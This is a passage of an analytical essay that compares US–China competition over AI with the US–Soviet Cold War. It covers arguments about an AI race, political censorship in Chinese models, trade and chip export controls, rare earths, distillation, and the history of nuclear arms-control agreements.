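Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, put more weight on power. In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), he predicted that AI systems far more capable than people would give whoever built them first a decisive military advantage, and warned that a dictator with such systems could crush all opposition and rule indefinitely. He argued that a comfortable American lead would leave time to make the technology safe, and that Washington could later offer China a deal from a position of strength.

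In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei still named the Chinese Communist Party as the government he feared most in this respect, but he also listed democratic governments and AI companies among those who might abuse the technology. He proposed that democracies use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. This argument is better than his 2024 version because it does not assume that AI is safe for democracy whenever a company in a democratic country owns it.

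These arguments combine a claim about power with one about ideology. The first is that the leader in AI will gain enough of an advantage to dominate others. The second is that an autocracy would use this advantage much worse than a democracy would. Ding's history casts doubt on the first claim, at least for economic power, since early inventors have often lost their lead. China's use of facial recognition and AI against the Uyghur minority in Xinjiang is strong evidence for the second. But Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, observes that American agencies have also been combining government databases and expanding facial recognition in immigration enforcement. He thinks Washington may be moving closer to Beijing than to most other democracies in how it uses AI in government.

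The White House mostly speaks of winning. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan is subtitled "Winning the Race" and calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Werbach contrasts this with the Biden administration, which thought the United States could lead the race but not necessarily finish it, and with Xi, who has told officials to "take the lead and win advantages". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, said the aim was for as much of the world's AI use as possible to run on American models and hardware. This goal concerns market share and leverage, and an autocracy can help meet it. In 2025 Washington approved sales of advanced AI chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both absolute monarchies, while restricting what China could buy.

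The plan did keep some ideological goals. It called for American open models "founded on American values" and told a government testing centre to check Chinese models for Party talking points and censorship. The White House was still treating AI as partly a contest of values five months before its national security strategy played down values almost everywhere else.

### Critics of the race

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argues that people who describe a race for decisive dominance have offered little evidence that China's leaders are racing towards superintelligence, and that Beijing has concentrated more on practical uses of AI. He also fears that American talk of permanent dominance could start such a race by persuading China's leaders that they must compete.

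He and Heeks found similar objections when they reviewed 62 publications on the idea of an "AI cold war", a phrase they trace to an October 2018 article in *Wired*. Critics in their survey say the idea exaggerates China's abilities and helps large technology companies resist regulation and win public money. Several also warn that it makes research cooperation harder and reduces a world of many countries to two camps. Altman and Amodei have a commercial interest in government support and in limits on Chinese competitors, which is a reason to check their claims but does not make them false.

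Later events have weakened the charge of exaggeration more than the others. A 2024 article cited by He and Heeks counted 61 notable American models and 15 from China. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as some leading American models and was free to download. But Chinese companies can be close competitors without their government having the aims that Aschenbrenner feared. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument concerns those aims, and a successful model is weak evidence about them.

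### Do the models themselves carry an ideology?

Chinese law requires AI models to have political content. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require companies that offer generative AI to the public in China to uphold "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism and, as the Party defines them, democracy and freedom. The rules also forbid output that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. Under a technical document from 2024, a company must keep at least 500 test questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of them. The company must also keep at least 500 that the model should answer, including questions about China's political system and history. The model may refuse no more than 5 percent of this second set, so it would fail if it refused every political question.

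In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, most of which measured skill and security. In the political test, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many Chinese Communist Party claims that the centre classed as inaccurate or misleading as the American models did. It is plausible that DeepSeek's models repeat more of these claims, but the centre belongs to one of the rival governments, chose the claims itself and did not run a matching test for misleading claims that Washington favours.

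In a 2026 *PNAS Nexus* study, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu found the same difference by another method. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek refused to answer 36 percent of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3 percent. The Chinese models also censored more than the American ones when asked in English, so the language of the question cannot explain the whole gap. Some of the models were old when the study came out, and because the questions were chosen for their sensitivity in China, the results are weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would meet a refusal.

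American models also have political leanings, though of a different kind. In 2025 Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall showed more than 10,000 Americans the answers that 24 models gave to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the models leaned left. The study measured how Americans perceived the answers, not their accuracy. Maarten Buyl and colleagues at Ghent University asked models from several regions to describe about 4,000 political figures and scored how favourable each description was. The scores differed between Western and Chinese models, but also among the American ones.

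The US government now has its own rules on ideology in language models. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only models that meet standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", and named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the ideology to avoid. The order covers what agencies buy, so an American company can still sell a model that criticises the president. The Chinese rules cover what the public in China may use, and they prohibit Chinese companies from offering the public there a model that calls for an end to Party rule.

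The Chinese models' answers mostly protect the Party's reputation and avoid subjects such as the Tiananmen killings. None of these studies found the models urging foreigners to set up Leninist parties, so the evidence fits a defensive ideology better than a universalist one. A defensive ideology can still affect people abroad who use the models to learn about China. However, they do not have to accept the built-in limits, because anyone can modify a model that is free to download. Within weeks of R1's release, the American company Perplexity published a version it had retrained to answer questions about some 300 topics that Beijing censors.

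## How do US–China economic ties compare with Cold War separation?

Americans can download Chinese AI models, buy Chinese batteries and hire Chinese engineers. The American and Soviet economies had very few links of this kind. US–China links could make cooperation easier, because both countries would lose heavily from a complete break and so have a reason to keep relations tolerable. But the links also let each country threaten to cut off something the other needs, which could make cooperation harder.

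### What the two pairs of countries bought from each other

Before inflation adjustment, US–Soviet goods trade peaked at $5.0 billion in 1989, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Trade in Goods with USSR*. Adjusted for inflation, trade was larger in 1979, when it totaled $4.5 billion in that year's dollars (Kornis, Guthrie and colleagues, 1980, *22d Quarterly Report to the Congress and the Trade Policy Committee*). US–China trade peaked at $690.6 billion in 2022 (Liu, 2023, *US-China trade defies talk of decoupling to hit record high in 2022*).

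| Partner and period | US exports | US imports | Total | Share of all US goods trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1979 | $3.6bn | $0.9bn | $4.5bn | 1.2% |
| Soviet Union, 1989 | $4.3bn | $0.7bn | $5.0bn | 0.6% |
| China, 2022 | $153.8bn | $536.8bn | $690.6bn | 13% |
| China, 2025 | $106.3bn | $308.4bn | $414.7bn | 7.4% |
| China, January–July 2026 | $65.2bn | $156.4bn | $221.6bn | 6.3% |

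The United States and China traded as much in about ten days of 2022 as the United States and the Soviet Union did in all of 1979, adjusted for inflation.

The US–China figure has since fallen substantially. Trump's tariffs and China's retaliation reduced both imports and exports in 2025. The American trade deficit with China shrank by nearly a third to $202 billion (Newsday, 2026), the smallest in more than two decades (Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Tariffs Send US Trade Deficit With China to 21-Year Low*, 2026).

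US–China trade in the first seven months of 2026 was 14.5 percent lower than in the same months of 2025. The whole decline came between January and May, and most of those months in 2025 were before the highest tariffs took hold. In June and July, trade was about 12 percent higher than a year earlier. It reached $41.1 billion in September, for a nine-month total of nearly $300 billion, according to an analysis of American customs figures by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ, *Торговый оборот США и Китая за сентябрь вырос на 14,6%* (2026). The two countries seem to have settled at a lower level of trade, though China's share is still several times what the Soviet Union's was.

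What two countries trade matters as much as how much they trade. Farm goods made up 78 percent of American exports to the Soviet Union in 1979, and Zeimetz's *USSR Agricultural Trade* puts grain alone at about 70 percent. Gold made up more than half of what Americans bought from the Soviet Union. Kornis and colleagues record only $22.6 million of computers and computer parts sold to the Soviet Union that year. An American factory in 1979 could have lost any Soviet suppliers it had without disruption. Many American factories today buy Chinese motors, magnets or circuit boards, and some don't know it because the parts come from a supplier's supplier.

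In 1979 the United States still traded twice as much with the Soviet Union as with China, but in the first quarter of 1980 it traded more with China. President Carter suspended much of the Soviet trade in January, after the invasion of Afghanistan, and on 1 February a trade agreement gave Chinese goods the normal American tariff rates, which Soviet goods did not receive. Both governments were Communist, and Washington's reasons for treating them differently had little to do with either one's doctrine.

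### Students and scientists

The contrast is even greater in exchanges of people. Under a 1958 agreement, Washington and Moscow exchanged about twenty graduate students a year each way, and later about fifty. Yale Richmond, an American diplomat who ran some of the exchanges, estimated that all the programmes together brought some 50,000 Soviet citizens to the United States in thirty years, including scientists, musicians and officials. American universities enrolled about 266,000 students from China in the 2024–25 academic year alone. The number had peaked at about 372,500 five years earlier, according to the Institute of International Education. Fewer than 1,000 Americans were studying in China in 2024, compared with roughly 15,000 a decade or so before.

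Even a small student exchange can have large effects. The first Soviet students at Columbia University in 1958 included Alexander Yakovlev, who thirty years later was Gorbachev's closest adviser on political reform, and Oleg Kalugin, a KGB officer. American officials have long considered that Chinese students might likewise become reformers or be spies, and in recent years they have worried more about spying.

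American and Soviet scientists rarely wrote papers together, but about a quarter of American scientific papers with a foreign co-author in 2018 had a Chinese one, according to the US National Science Foundation. Stanford University's AI Index found that US–China collaborations in AI roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021 and were about two and a half times as common as collaborations between Britain and China, the next most frequent pair. Growth had nearly stopped by the end of that period. Will Knight of *Wired* found that 141 of the 5,290 papers he analysed from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, the field's largest, had authors at both American and Chinese institutions. That was about 3 percent, similar to the year before, when the count was 134 of 4,497.

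Counts of joint papers don't measure how many researchers have moved from China to the United States. The think tank MacroPolo found that researchers with first degrees from China made up 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022, slightly more than those with first degrees from the United States. No American weapons laboratory or computer company of the 1960s depended on Soviet graduates in this way.

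Both governments have become more cautious about formal cooperation. They renewed their 1979 science agreement in December 2024, but limited it to basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies, including AI. The remaining contact in AI therefore depends mostly on universities, companies and individual researchers, and either government could restrict it further without breaking an agreement.

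### Are two economic blocs forming?

Trade between two countries can fall without the world splitting into camps. *Changing Global Linkages* (Gopinath, Gourinchas and colleagues, 2024) compares recent trade and investment with those of the Cold War to see whether such a split is happening. The study came out as an International Monetary Fund working paper and appeared in the *Journal of International Economics* in 2025.

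The analysis assigns countries to blocs based on their votes in the UN General Assembly. A statistical model uses each country's record of yes votes, no votes and abstentions to place it on a line, and the distance between two countries measures how far apart their governments are. The quarter of countries closest to the United States form one bloc, the quarter closest to China form the other, and the rest count as nonaligned.

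Then they estimated a gravity model. Economists use the name because trade between two countries tends to rise with the size of their economies and fall with the distance between them, much as gravity does with mass and distance. In simplified form, the model explains trade between a seller and a buyer in a given quarter by adding up:

- a fixed effect for the pair, which absorbs distance, language and shared history
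- an effect for the seller in that quarter and another for the buyer, which absorb booms, recessions and policies that apply to all partners
- β₁, if the two are in opposite blocs and the date is after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022
- β₂, if at least one of them is nonaligned and the date is after the invasion

The comparison group is pairs of countries within the same bloc, so β₁ measures how much trade between blocs changed relative to trade within them. The economists estimated it at −0.1244. Because the model works in proportions, the percentage change is e^(−0.1244) − 1, or about −12 percent. The same calculation for the number of announced foreign investment projects gives about −20 percent. Both results hold when the economists leave out the United States and China, so the split extends beyond those two countries.

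For the Cold War, the method gives a fall of 67 percent. Trade between the blocs fell from 10–15 percent of world trade to less than 5 percent. The decline took at least five years after 1947 to become significant and more than a decade to reach its lowest point, so the recent split is not far behind the Cold War split at the same stage.

The recent estimates are less certain than the round numbers make them look. The investment result is only weakly significant, and when the blocs are defined more narrowly, neither result is statistically distinguishable from zero in the most demanding version of the model. Much of the early drop also came from the collapse of Russia's trade with Europe after war and sanctions, which had little to do with China. UN votes are an imperfect guide too, because how a government votes on Palestine or disarmament may not match which side it would take in a crisis.

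The Cold War estimate, by contrast, is probably too small, because Gopinath and colleagues put China in the Eastern bloc throughout that period. When China and the Soviet Union fell out in the 1960s, their lost trade counted as a decline within a bloc, and when Americans began buying Chinese goods in the 1970s, that counted as growth between blocs. Both effects made the divide look narrower than the one between the United States and the Soviet Union.

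The world economy is much more open than it was early in the Cold War. Global goods trade was about 12 percent of world output in 1947–52 and averaged 44 percent in 2019–23. Primary goods such as food, fuel and ores made up more than 40 percent of trade in the earlier period, compared with 14 percent recently. Companies now spread the making of a single product over several countries, so a break between blocs would interrupt production as well as sales.

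### Countries in between

Some of the trade that the United States and China used to do directly now passes through other countries. Gopinath and colleagues call countries such as Mexico and Vietnam "connectors". Chinese companies export parts to them or build factories there, and those countries export more to the United States. Across 57 nonaligned countries, the ones that gained a larger share of American imports after 2017 also tended to take a larger share of Chinese exports and attract more Chinese investment. The economists found no such pattern among 81 countries in the 1950s. India and Egypt traded with both blocs then, but they were too poor and their trade barriers were too high for them to assemble one bloc's parts into goods for the other.

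China's share of American goods imports fell from 22 percent in 2017 to 14 percent in 2023 and 7.5 percent in the first seven months of 2026. The United States took 11 percent of China's exports in 2025, down from 19 percent in 2018, while Chinese shipments to Vietnam rose by nearly 23 percent and those to Thailand by more than 20 percent, according to S&P Global. Between January and July 2026, American imports from Vietnam were 41 percent higher than a year before, and those from Thailand were 72 percent higher.

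These figures don't measure how much Chinese content is inside a Vietnamese laptop. Some companies do little more than change the label, while others have built factories. Gopinath and colleagues call their finding a correlation. If it does reflect rerouted trade, tariffs have made American supply chains longer without making them much less dependent on China.

AI explains part of the shift. American imports of computers doubled in the first seven months of 2026, to $221 billion, as companies filled new data centres. Much of that equipment comes from Taiwan, whose sales to the United States rose by 60 percent to $162 billion and overtook China's. The AI boom has therefore moved American dependence from China to Taiwan, which Beijing claims and Washington arms, and which is the most likely cause of a war between them.

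### From dependence to coercion

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained in 2019 why links like these can become weapons. Economic networks tend to concentrate in a few hubs, such as a payments system that most banks use or a factory that only one company knows how to build. A government with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or cut an opponent off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. They named this use of hubs weaponised interdependence. It requires a hub that the target cannot easily avoid and a government with the laws and officials to control it.

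Carter's embargo failed the first condition. He stopped sales of feed grain, fertiliser and advanced equipment, but let through the grain promised in a 1975 agreement. Canada, Australia and the European Community agreed not to make up the difference, and American dockworkers refused to load Soviet ships. The Commerce Department cut its forecast of 1980 exports to the Soviet Union from $4.8 billion to $1.5 billion. But the agricultural economist Carl Zulauf recounts that Argentina sold grain to the Soviet Union, American farmers found other buyers, and a 1986 government study concluded that the embargo had rearranged trade with little short-run effect on the quantity of American exports. Ronald Reagan lifted the grain embargo in 1981, and Soviet troops stayed in Afghanistan until 1989.

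### Chips and the memory of CoCom

Western governments had more success in withholding technology. From 1950 they coordinated their controls through CoCom, a committee in Paris that listed the arms, nuclear equipment and civilian goods with military uses that members would not sell to Communist countries. By 1980 it included Japan and every NATO member except Iceland. CoCom had no treaty and decided by consensus, so any member could block a change. Some restricted goods still got through. In the early 1980s a Toshiba subsidiary and a Norwegian company sold the Soviet navy machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers. Soviet engineers also copied IBM's System/360 computers. The copies worked, but they tied Soviet computing to designs that were already several years old.

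The chip controls that the Biden administration introduced in October 2022 have the same aim but work differently. AI chips depend on the kind of hub that Farrell and Newman describe. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the best ones, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines that print their finest features. American law covers foreign factories that use American tools or software, so Washington can often act without a committee. It still needed the Dutch and Japanese governments, which agreed in 2023 to restrict exports of their own companies' machines.

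The larger difference is that CoCom kept apart two economies that had hardly exchanged any technology, whereas Washington is trying to separate industries that grew up together. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, earned $17 billion from customers in China and Hong Kong in the year to January 2025, despite the controls. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. The controls evidently hindered China somewhat, although they did not stop DeepSeek from releasing R1 a few months later.

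The United States then loosened its chip export controls. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. CoCom governments never took a share of the revenue from sales to Moscow. The H200 is a generation behind Nvidia's best chips but far more powerful than anything Washington had been allowing into China. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider licences case by case.

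Supporters of the sales argue that Chinese developers who rely on American chips will be slower to build a rival industry. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in 2025 that he wanted them "addicted" to American technology. Opponents reply that the chips let Chinese companies train better models now, while the dependence may never develop. Beijing appears to have taken Lutnick's remark seriously, and if it expects to lose access to American chips later, it has good reason to refuse some of them now. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying an earlier, weaker Nvidia chip and held up the first H200 orders, despite the shortage, because they wanted customers for domestic chips.

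### Rare earths

China has economic leverage of its own because it refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, and makes most of those magnets. Electric motors, missiles, hard drives and chipmaking machines need these magnets. In April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of the metals and for magnets containing them. Within weeks some carmakers had run short, and Ford closed a Chicago factory for several days.

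In October Beijing announced much wider rules that covered foreign-made products containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, closely following the American rule on foreign chips. Beijing also said it would review case by case any exports for making advanced chips or for AI research with potential military uses. Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff, and three weeks later the two sides agreed to a truce under which Beijing suspended the October rules for a year.

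Soviet leaders never had leverage like this. The United States bought Soviet chromium and titanium, but it could buy from other suppliers, and cutting off American buyers would have cost Moscow foreign currency it badly needed. China's controls worked faster than America's because a car factory runs out of magnets in weeks, while a company that can't buy new AI chips can keep using its old ones for years.

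This kind of coercion weakens with use because each country works to reduce its dependence on the other. In July 2025 the Pentagon became the largest shareholder in MP Materials, the main American rare-earth miner, and guaranteed it a minimum price. Beijing has spent heavily on chip factories for the same reason. New mines, refineries and chip plants take years to build, so both countries will remain exposed for some time.

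### Distillation

Customs officers cannot stop a model's answers at the border as they can a crate of chips. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The weaker model gains some of the stronger one's abilities at a fraction of the cost. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to distill theirs to build competing products.

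In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Anthropic had made a similar complaint in February, saying that about 24,000 fraudulent accounts had exchanged more than 16 million messages with its Claude models. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation to their American counterparts as a standard technique. One US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The scale of the traffic suggests that the companies found distillation useful. It is much harder to say how far behind they would be without it, because DeepSeek and others have also published engineering advances that American laboratories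 study.

Distillation weakens the chip controls, because it lets a company with fewer chips skip some of the computing that others had to do. It also makes Chinese developers depend on access to American models, and the few companies that provide this access can see who is asking what. Both of the effects Farrell and Newman describe apply here, since Anthropic found the accounts by watching their traffic and then closed them. IBM could not monitor or cut off the Soviet engineers who copied its computers, because they worked from machines they already had.

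### Does trade make rivals cooperate?

Extensive trade between Britain and Germany did not prevent war in 1914, which is the usual counterexample to the old belief that trade keeps the peace. Before the war, Britain was Germany's largest export market, Germany was one of Britain's best customers, and London insurers covered German merchant ships against loss. In *The Great Illusion*, a bestseller of 1910, Norman Angell argued that economies had become so entangled that conquest could no longer pay, and he was right about the cost of war.

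The First World War alone does not settle whether trade prevents war, though. Political scientists Erik Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu point out that the 1914 crisis began among Austria-Hungary, Serbia and Russia, which had much weaker economic ties to one another than the Western powers did. Britain and Germany had settled several earlier disputes peacefully, but their alliances drew them into a dispute between other countries. On this reading, trade restrained countries with close economic ties from fighting each other but could not keep them out of other countries' disputes. A US–China war over Taiwan might similarly begin with a decision made in Taipei.

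In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), Dale Copeland of the University of Virginia offers a way to reconcile the two sides. He argues that leaders care less about how much they trade today than about how much they expect to trade in future. A country that depends on trade has good reason to keep the peace if it expects markets to stay open, but it may decide to fight while it still can if it expects a rival to cut it off. Japan imported most of its oil from the United States in 1941, and attacked within months of the American embargo. Copeland explains 1914 similarly, claiming that German leaders feared exclusion from markets and raw materials. Japan is his stronger example, because many historians give more weight in 1914 to Russia's growing army and to the alliances.

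Neither current nor expected trade explains much about the timing of US–Soviet agreements. The two governments signed a nuclear test ban in 1963, when they traded almost nothing. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the year US–Soviet trade peaked in inflation-adjusted terms. Copeland's argument fits détente better, since Nixon deliberately offered trade as a reward for restraint. Soviet hopes for trade faded after Congress tied it to conditions on emigration, but the limits on nuclear weapons outlasted those hopes.

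More trade has not reliably meant better relations between the US and China either. Trade between them reached a record high in 2022. That August, Beijing broke off several military dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and in October Washington imposed the chip controls. Relations were better in 2026, when trade was much lower.

The 2025 truce is the best evidence that economic ties can restrain the two governments, but they bargained over the tariffs, minerals and chips they had been using to threaten each other. Fear of losing rare-earth magnets gives a government a reason to stop a trade war, but it doesn't give either government any particular reason to limit what its AI companies build.

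Copeland's theory suggests a further danger in the chip controls. If Chinese leaders believe Washington will always deny them the best chips, they have less to lose from a war that stops Taiwan from making them. American companies rely on Taiwan's factories more than ever. Selling China some chips made there would give Beijing a reason to keep the factories running, but it would also help Chinese AI developers catch up.

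## What made US–Soviet cooperation against catastrophe possible?

American and Soviet leaders had little trade to protect when they made their main nuclear agreements, so they must have had other reasons. These agreements are the best-known cases of survival cooperation, in which countries that remain rivals work together to lower the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy both. Some worked well, others did less than their signers promised, and the Soviet Union secretly violated one from the start.

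### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for controlling atomic energy to a new United Nations commission. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, from mining uranium to running reactors, and its inspectors could enter any country. No government could veto the punishment of violators. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of those it had. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed that governments ban and destroy the bombs first and settle the controls later. In December the commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet participation.

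Stalin distrusted any authority that capitalist governments would dominate, which was partly an ideological objection. He also had reasons that any ruler in his position might have had. The plan would have stopped the crash programme to build a bomb that he had ordered in August 1945, while the United States kept its own bombs for a transition of unknown length. Even after that, only the Americans would have known how to build one. Foreign inspectors would also have seen how badly the war had weakened his country.

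### What changed after Cuba

Seventeen years passed before the two governments made an agreement about the danger of nuclear war. Both proposed faster communication between leaders in their 1962 disarmament plans, according to FAS's *Hot Line Agreements*, but Moscow would not separate the idea from the rest of its plan. That October, Kennedy and Khrushchev had to negotiate over Soviet missiles in Cuba using messages that took hours to send, decode and translate.

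The following June their governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter line with a radio backup. The hotline restricted no weapons and cost very little, and Kennedy (1963) called it "a limited but practical step forward". During the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, American officials used it to keep Soviet leaders from misreading the movements of the US fleet in the Mediterranean.

The test ban was harder to reach. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded 231 nuclear weapons in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958 (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). Fallout from the tests alarmed people around the world. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. They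 did not settle who would staff the posts, or who would decide when inspectors could visit the site of a suspicious tremor.

Diplomats then argued about inspections for more than four years. Washington first wanted about 20 a year on Soviet territory, later thought 8 to 10 would be sufficient, and by 1963 Kennedy was willing to consider five or six. Moscow usually offered three, withdrew the offer in late 1961, and returned to two or three after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Soviet negotiators argued that instruments outside their borders were enough to detect tests, according to ADST's *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty LTBT* (2016). Khrushchev gave a franker reason in his memoirs, writing that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

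In July 1963 the negotiators gave up on banning underground tests, the only kind that seemed to need inspectors, and finished the treaty in 12 days. It banned explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The superpowers stopped testing in the open air, although France and China continued for years. The health benefit was probably large. In 2001, American government researchers tentatively estimated that fallout from 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States. But both sides moved their tests underground and kept developing weapons.

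The ban also eased a quarrel over Germany. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020) draws on the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who found that Moscow threatened West Berlin largely because it feared West Germany would acquire nuclear weapons. Without atmospheric tests, a country would find it much harder to build a bomb. American and Soviet officials implicitly agreed that West Germany would stay non-nuclear and Moscow would leave West Berlin alone.

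### Keeping the bomb from spreading

Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. The next year China, which the CIA had described as "near the margin of bare subsistence", tested its first bomb. This suggested that many other poor countries could do the same. A world with many nuclear powers would be more dangerous and harder for Washington and Moscow to dominate.

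Each side made a concession to get the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Washington quietly dropped a plan for a fleet of missile-carrying ships with crews from several NATO countries, which Moscow saw as a way for West Germany to get nuclear weapons. In late 1966 Moscow stopped demanding wording that would ban an existing NATO arrangement under which allied forces trained to deliver American bombs in wartime. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let international inspectors check their civil nuclear plants. The five countries that already had them promised only to "pursue" negotiations on disarmament.

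India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built bombs. Even so, only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared. American promises to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan are part of the reason. The treaty required little of the superpowers, since nearly all its limits applied to other countries.

### Missiles and warships

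The Incidents at Sea Agreement was one of several that the two governments signed at the Moscow summit of May 1972. Their navies had been harassing each other for years. In 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days, and in 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. The agreement let both navies keep their ships and missions, but required captains and pilots to stop simulating attacks on each other's ships and to signal their intentions when they came close. Officers from both navies would meet every year to go over what had gone wrong.

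Nixon and Brezhnev also signed the two nuclear agreements known together as SALT I. One of them, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, depended on mutual vulnerability, meaning that neither side could protect itself from unacceptable damage and both knew it. A government might be tempted to strike first if it believed it could shoot down most of the missiles its rival had left. The rival would fear this and build more missiles to overwhelm the defence. The treaty therefore allowed each side only two missile defence sites, too few to protect a country.

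The other agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years, at just over 1,050 land-based launchers for the United States and just over 1,600 for the Soviet Union, with separate limits for submarines. It did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry. The Nixon administration expected to have about 3,200 warheads on multiple-warhead missiles when the freeze expired in 1977. The economist Thomas Schelling, whose theories had helped justify SALT I, complained in 1985 that arms control had "gone off the tracks" because negotiators counted launchers while both sides made their weapons more accurate.

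Maurer argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) that governments often use arms control talks to gain an advantage as well as to cooperate. Nixon, for example, used them to cap a Soviet build-up that Congress did not want to pay to match, and to move the competition towards technology, where the United States was ahead.

### Smallpox and biological weapons

US–Soviet cooperation against smallpox began earlier and achieved more than any arms agreement between the two countries. In 1958 the Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed that the World Health Organization eradicate the disease. The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine. An American doctor, Donald Henderson, ran the expanded campaign that began in 1967, when smallpox was still killing perhaps two million people a year. The last natural infection occurred in Somalia in 1977. Neither country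 lost any military advantage by helping, and health workers had good reason to publicise the cases they found.

Governments treated disease very differently when it could be a weapon. In April 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned developing and stockpiling them. Soviet leaders then expanded their own weapons programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. It eventually employed tens of thousands of people, some of whom worked on turning smallpox into a weapon. Zhdanov himself chaired the secret council that guided the research in its early years.

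In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections. A government that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in 1969, and his officials thought germ weapons had little military use, so they saw little reason to fight for inspections. Inspections would have been difficult anyway, because a factory that grows microbes for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for weapons.

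### The conditions behind the successes

| Case | Danger leaders had already seen | How each side could check | Were the two sides roughly equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 (failed) | Hiroshima | Inspectors throughout Soviet territory | No, only one had the bomb |
| Smallpox eradication, 1958–80 | Centuries of epidemics | Public reports of cases | Not relevant |
| Hotline, 1963 | Slow messages over Cuba | Regular test messages | No |
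| Test Ban, 1963 | Cuba and fallout | Air samples and distant sensors | No |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | China's bomb | Inspectors in non-nuclear countries | Nearly |
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Collisions | Crews watching each other | Not needed |
| SALT I, 1972 | Cuba and the arms race | Satellites | Yes |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 (violated) | No comparable scare | None | Not relevant |

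Verification separates the successes from the failures better than any other factor here. In each success, neither superpower had to let the other's inspectors into its military sites. Baruch's plan required such access, and the Biological Weapons Convention had no checks. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* similarly describes the successful arms treaties as narrow in scope but strong on verification. Eight famous cases are too few to prove a rule, but the pattern makes sense because each government expected the other to cheat.

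Satellites made limits on missiles possible. American satellites began returning photographs in August 1960, and by late 1961 they had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles, despite Khrushchev's boasts. After that, he had fewer secrets to protect by keeping inspectors out. Missile silos take months to dig and are easy to see from above, but satellites cannot count the warheads inside a missile. This is one reason SALT I limited launchers rather than warheads. In the ABM Treaty, both governments promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide anything the treaty covered.

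Mutual vulnerability made some cooperation possible before the two sides reached nuclear parity. In 1963 the United States still had many more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union, but Cameron notes that Kennedy had realised an American first strike could not meaningfully reduce the damage from Soviet retaliation. This vulnerability was reason enough for a hotline and a test ban. But a freeze on the number of weapons would have locked the weaker side into inferiority, so Moscow put off serious talks on missiles until late in Lyndon Johnson's presidency, when its build-up was closing the gap.

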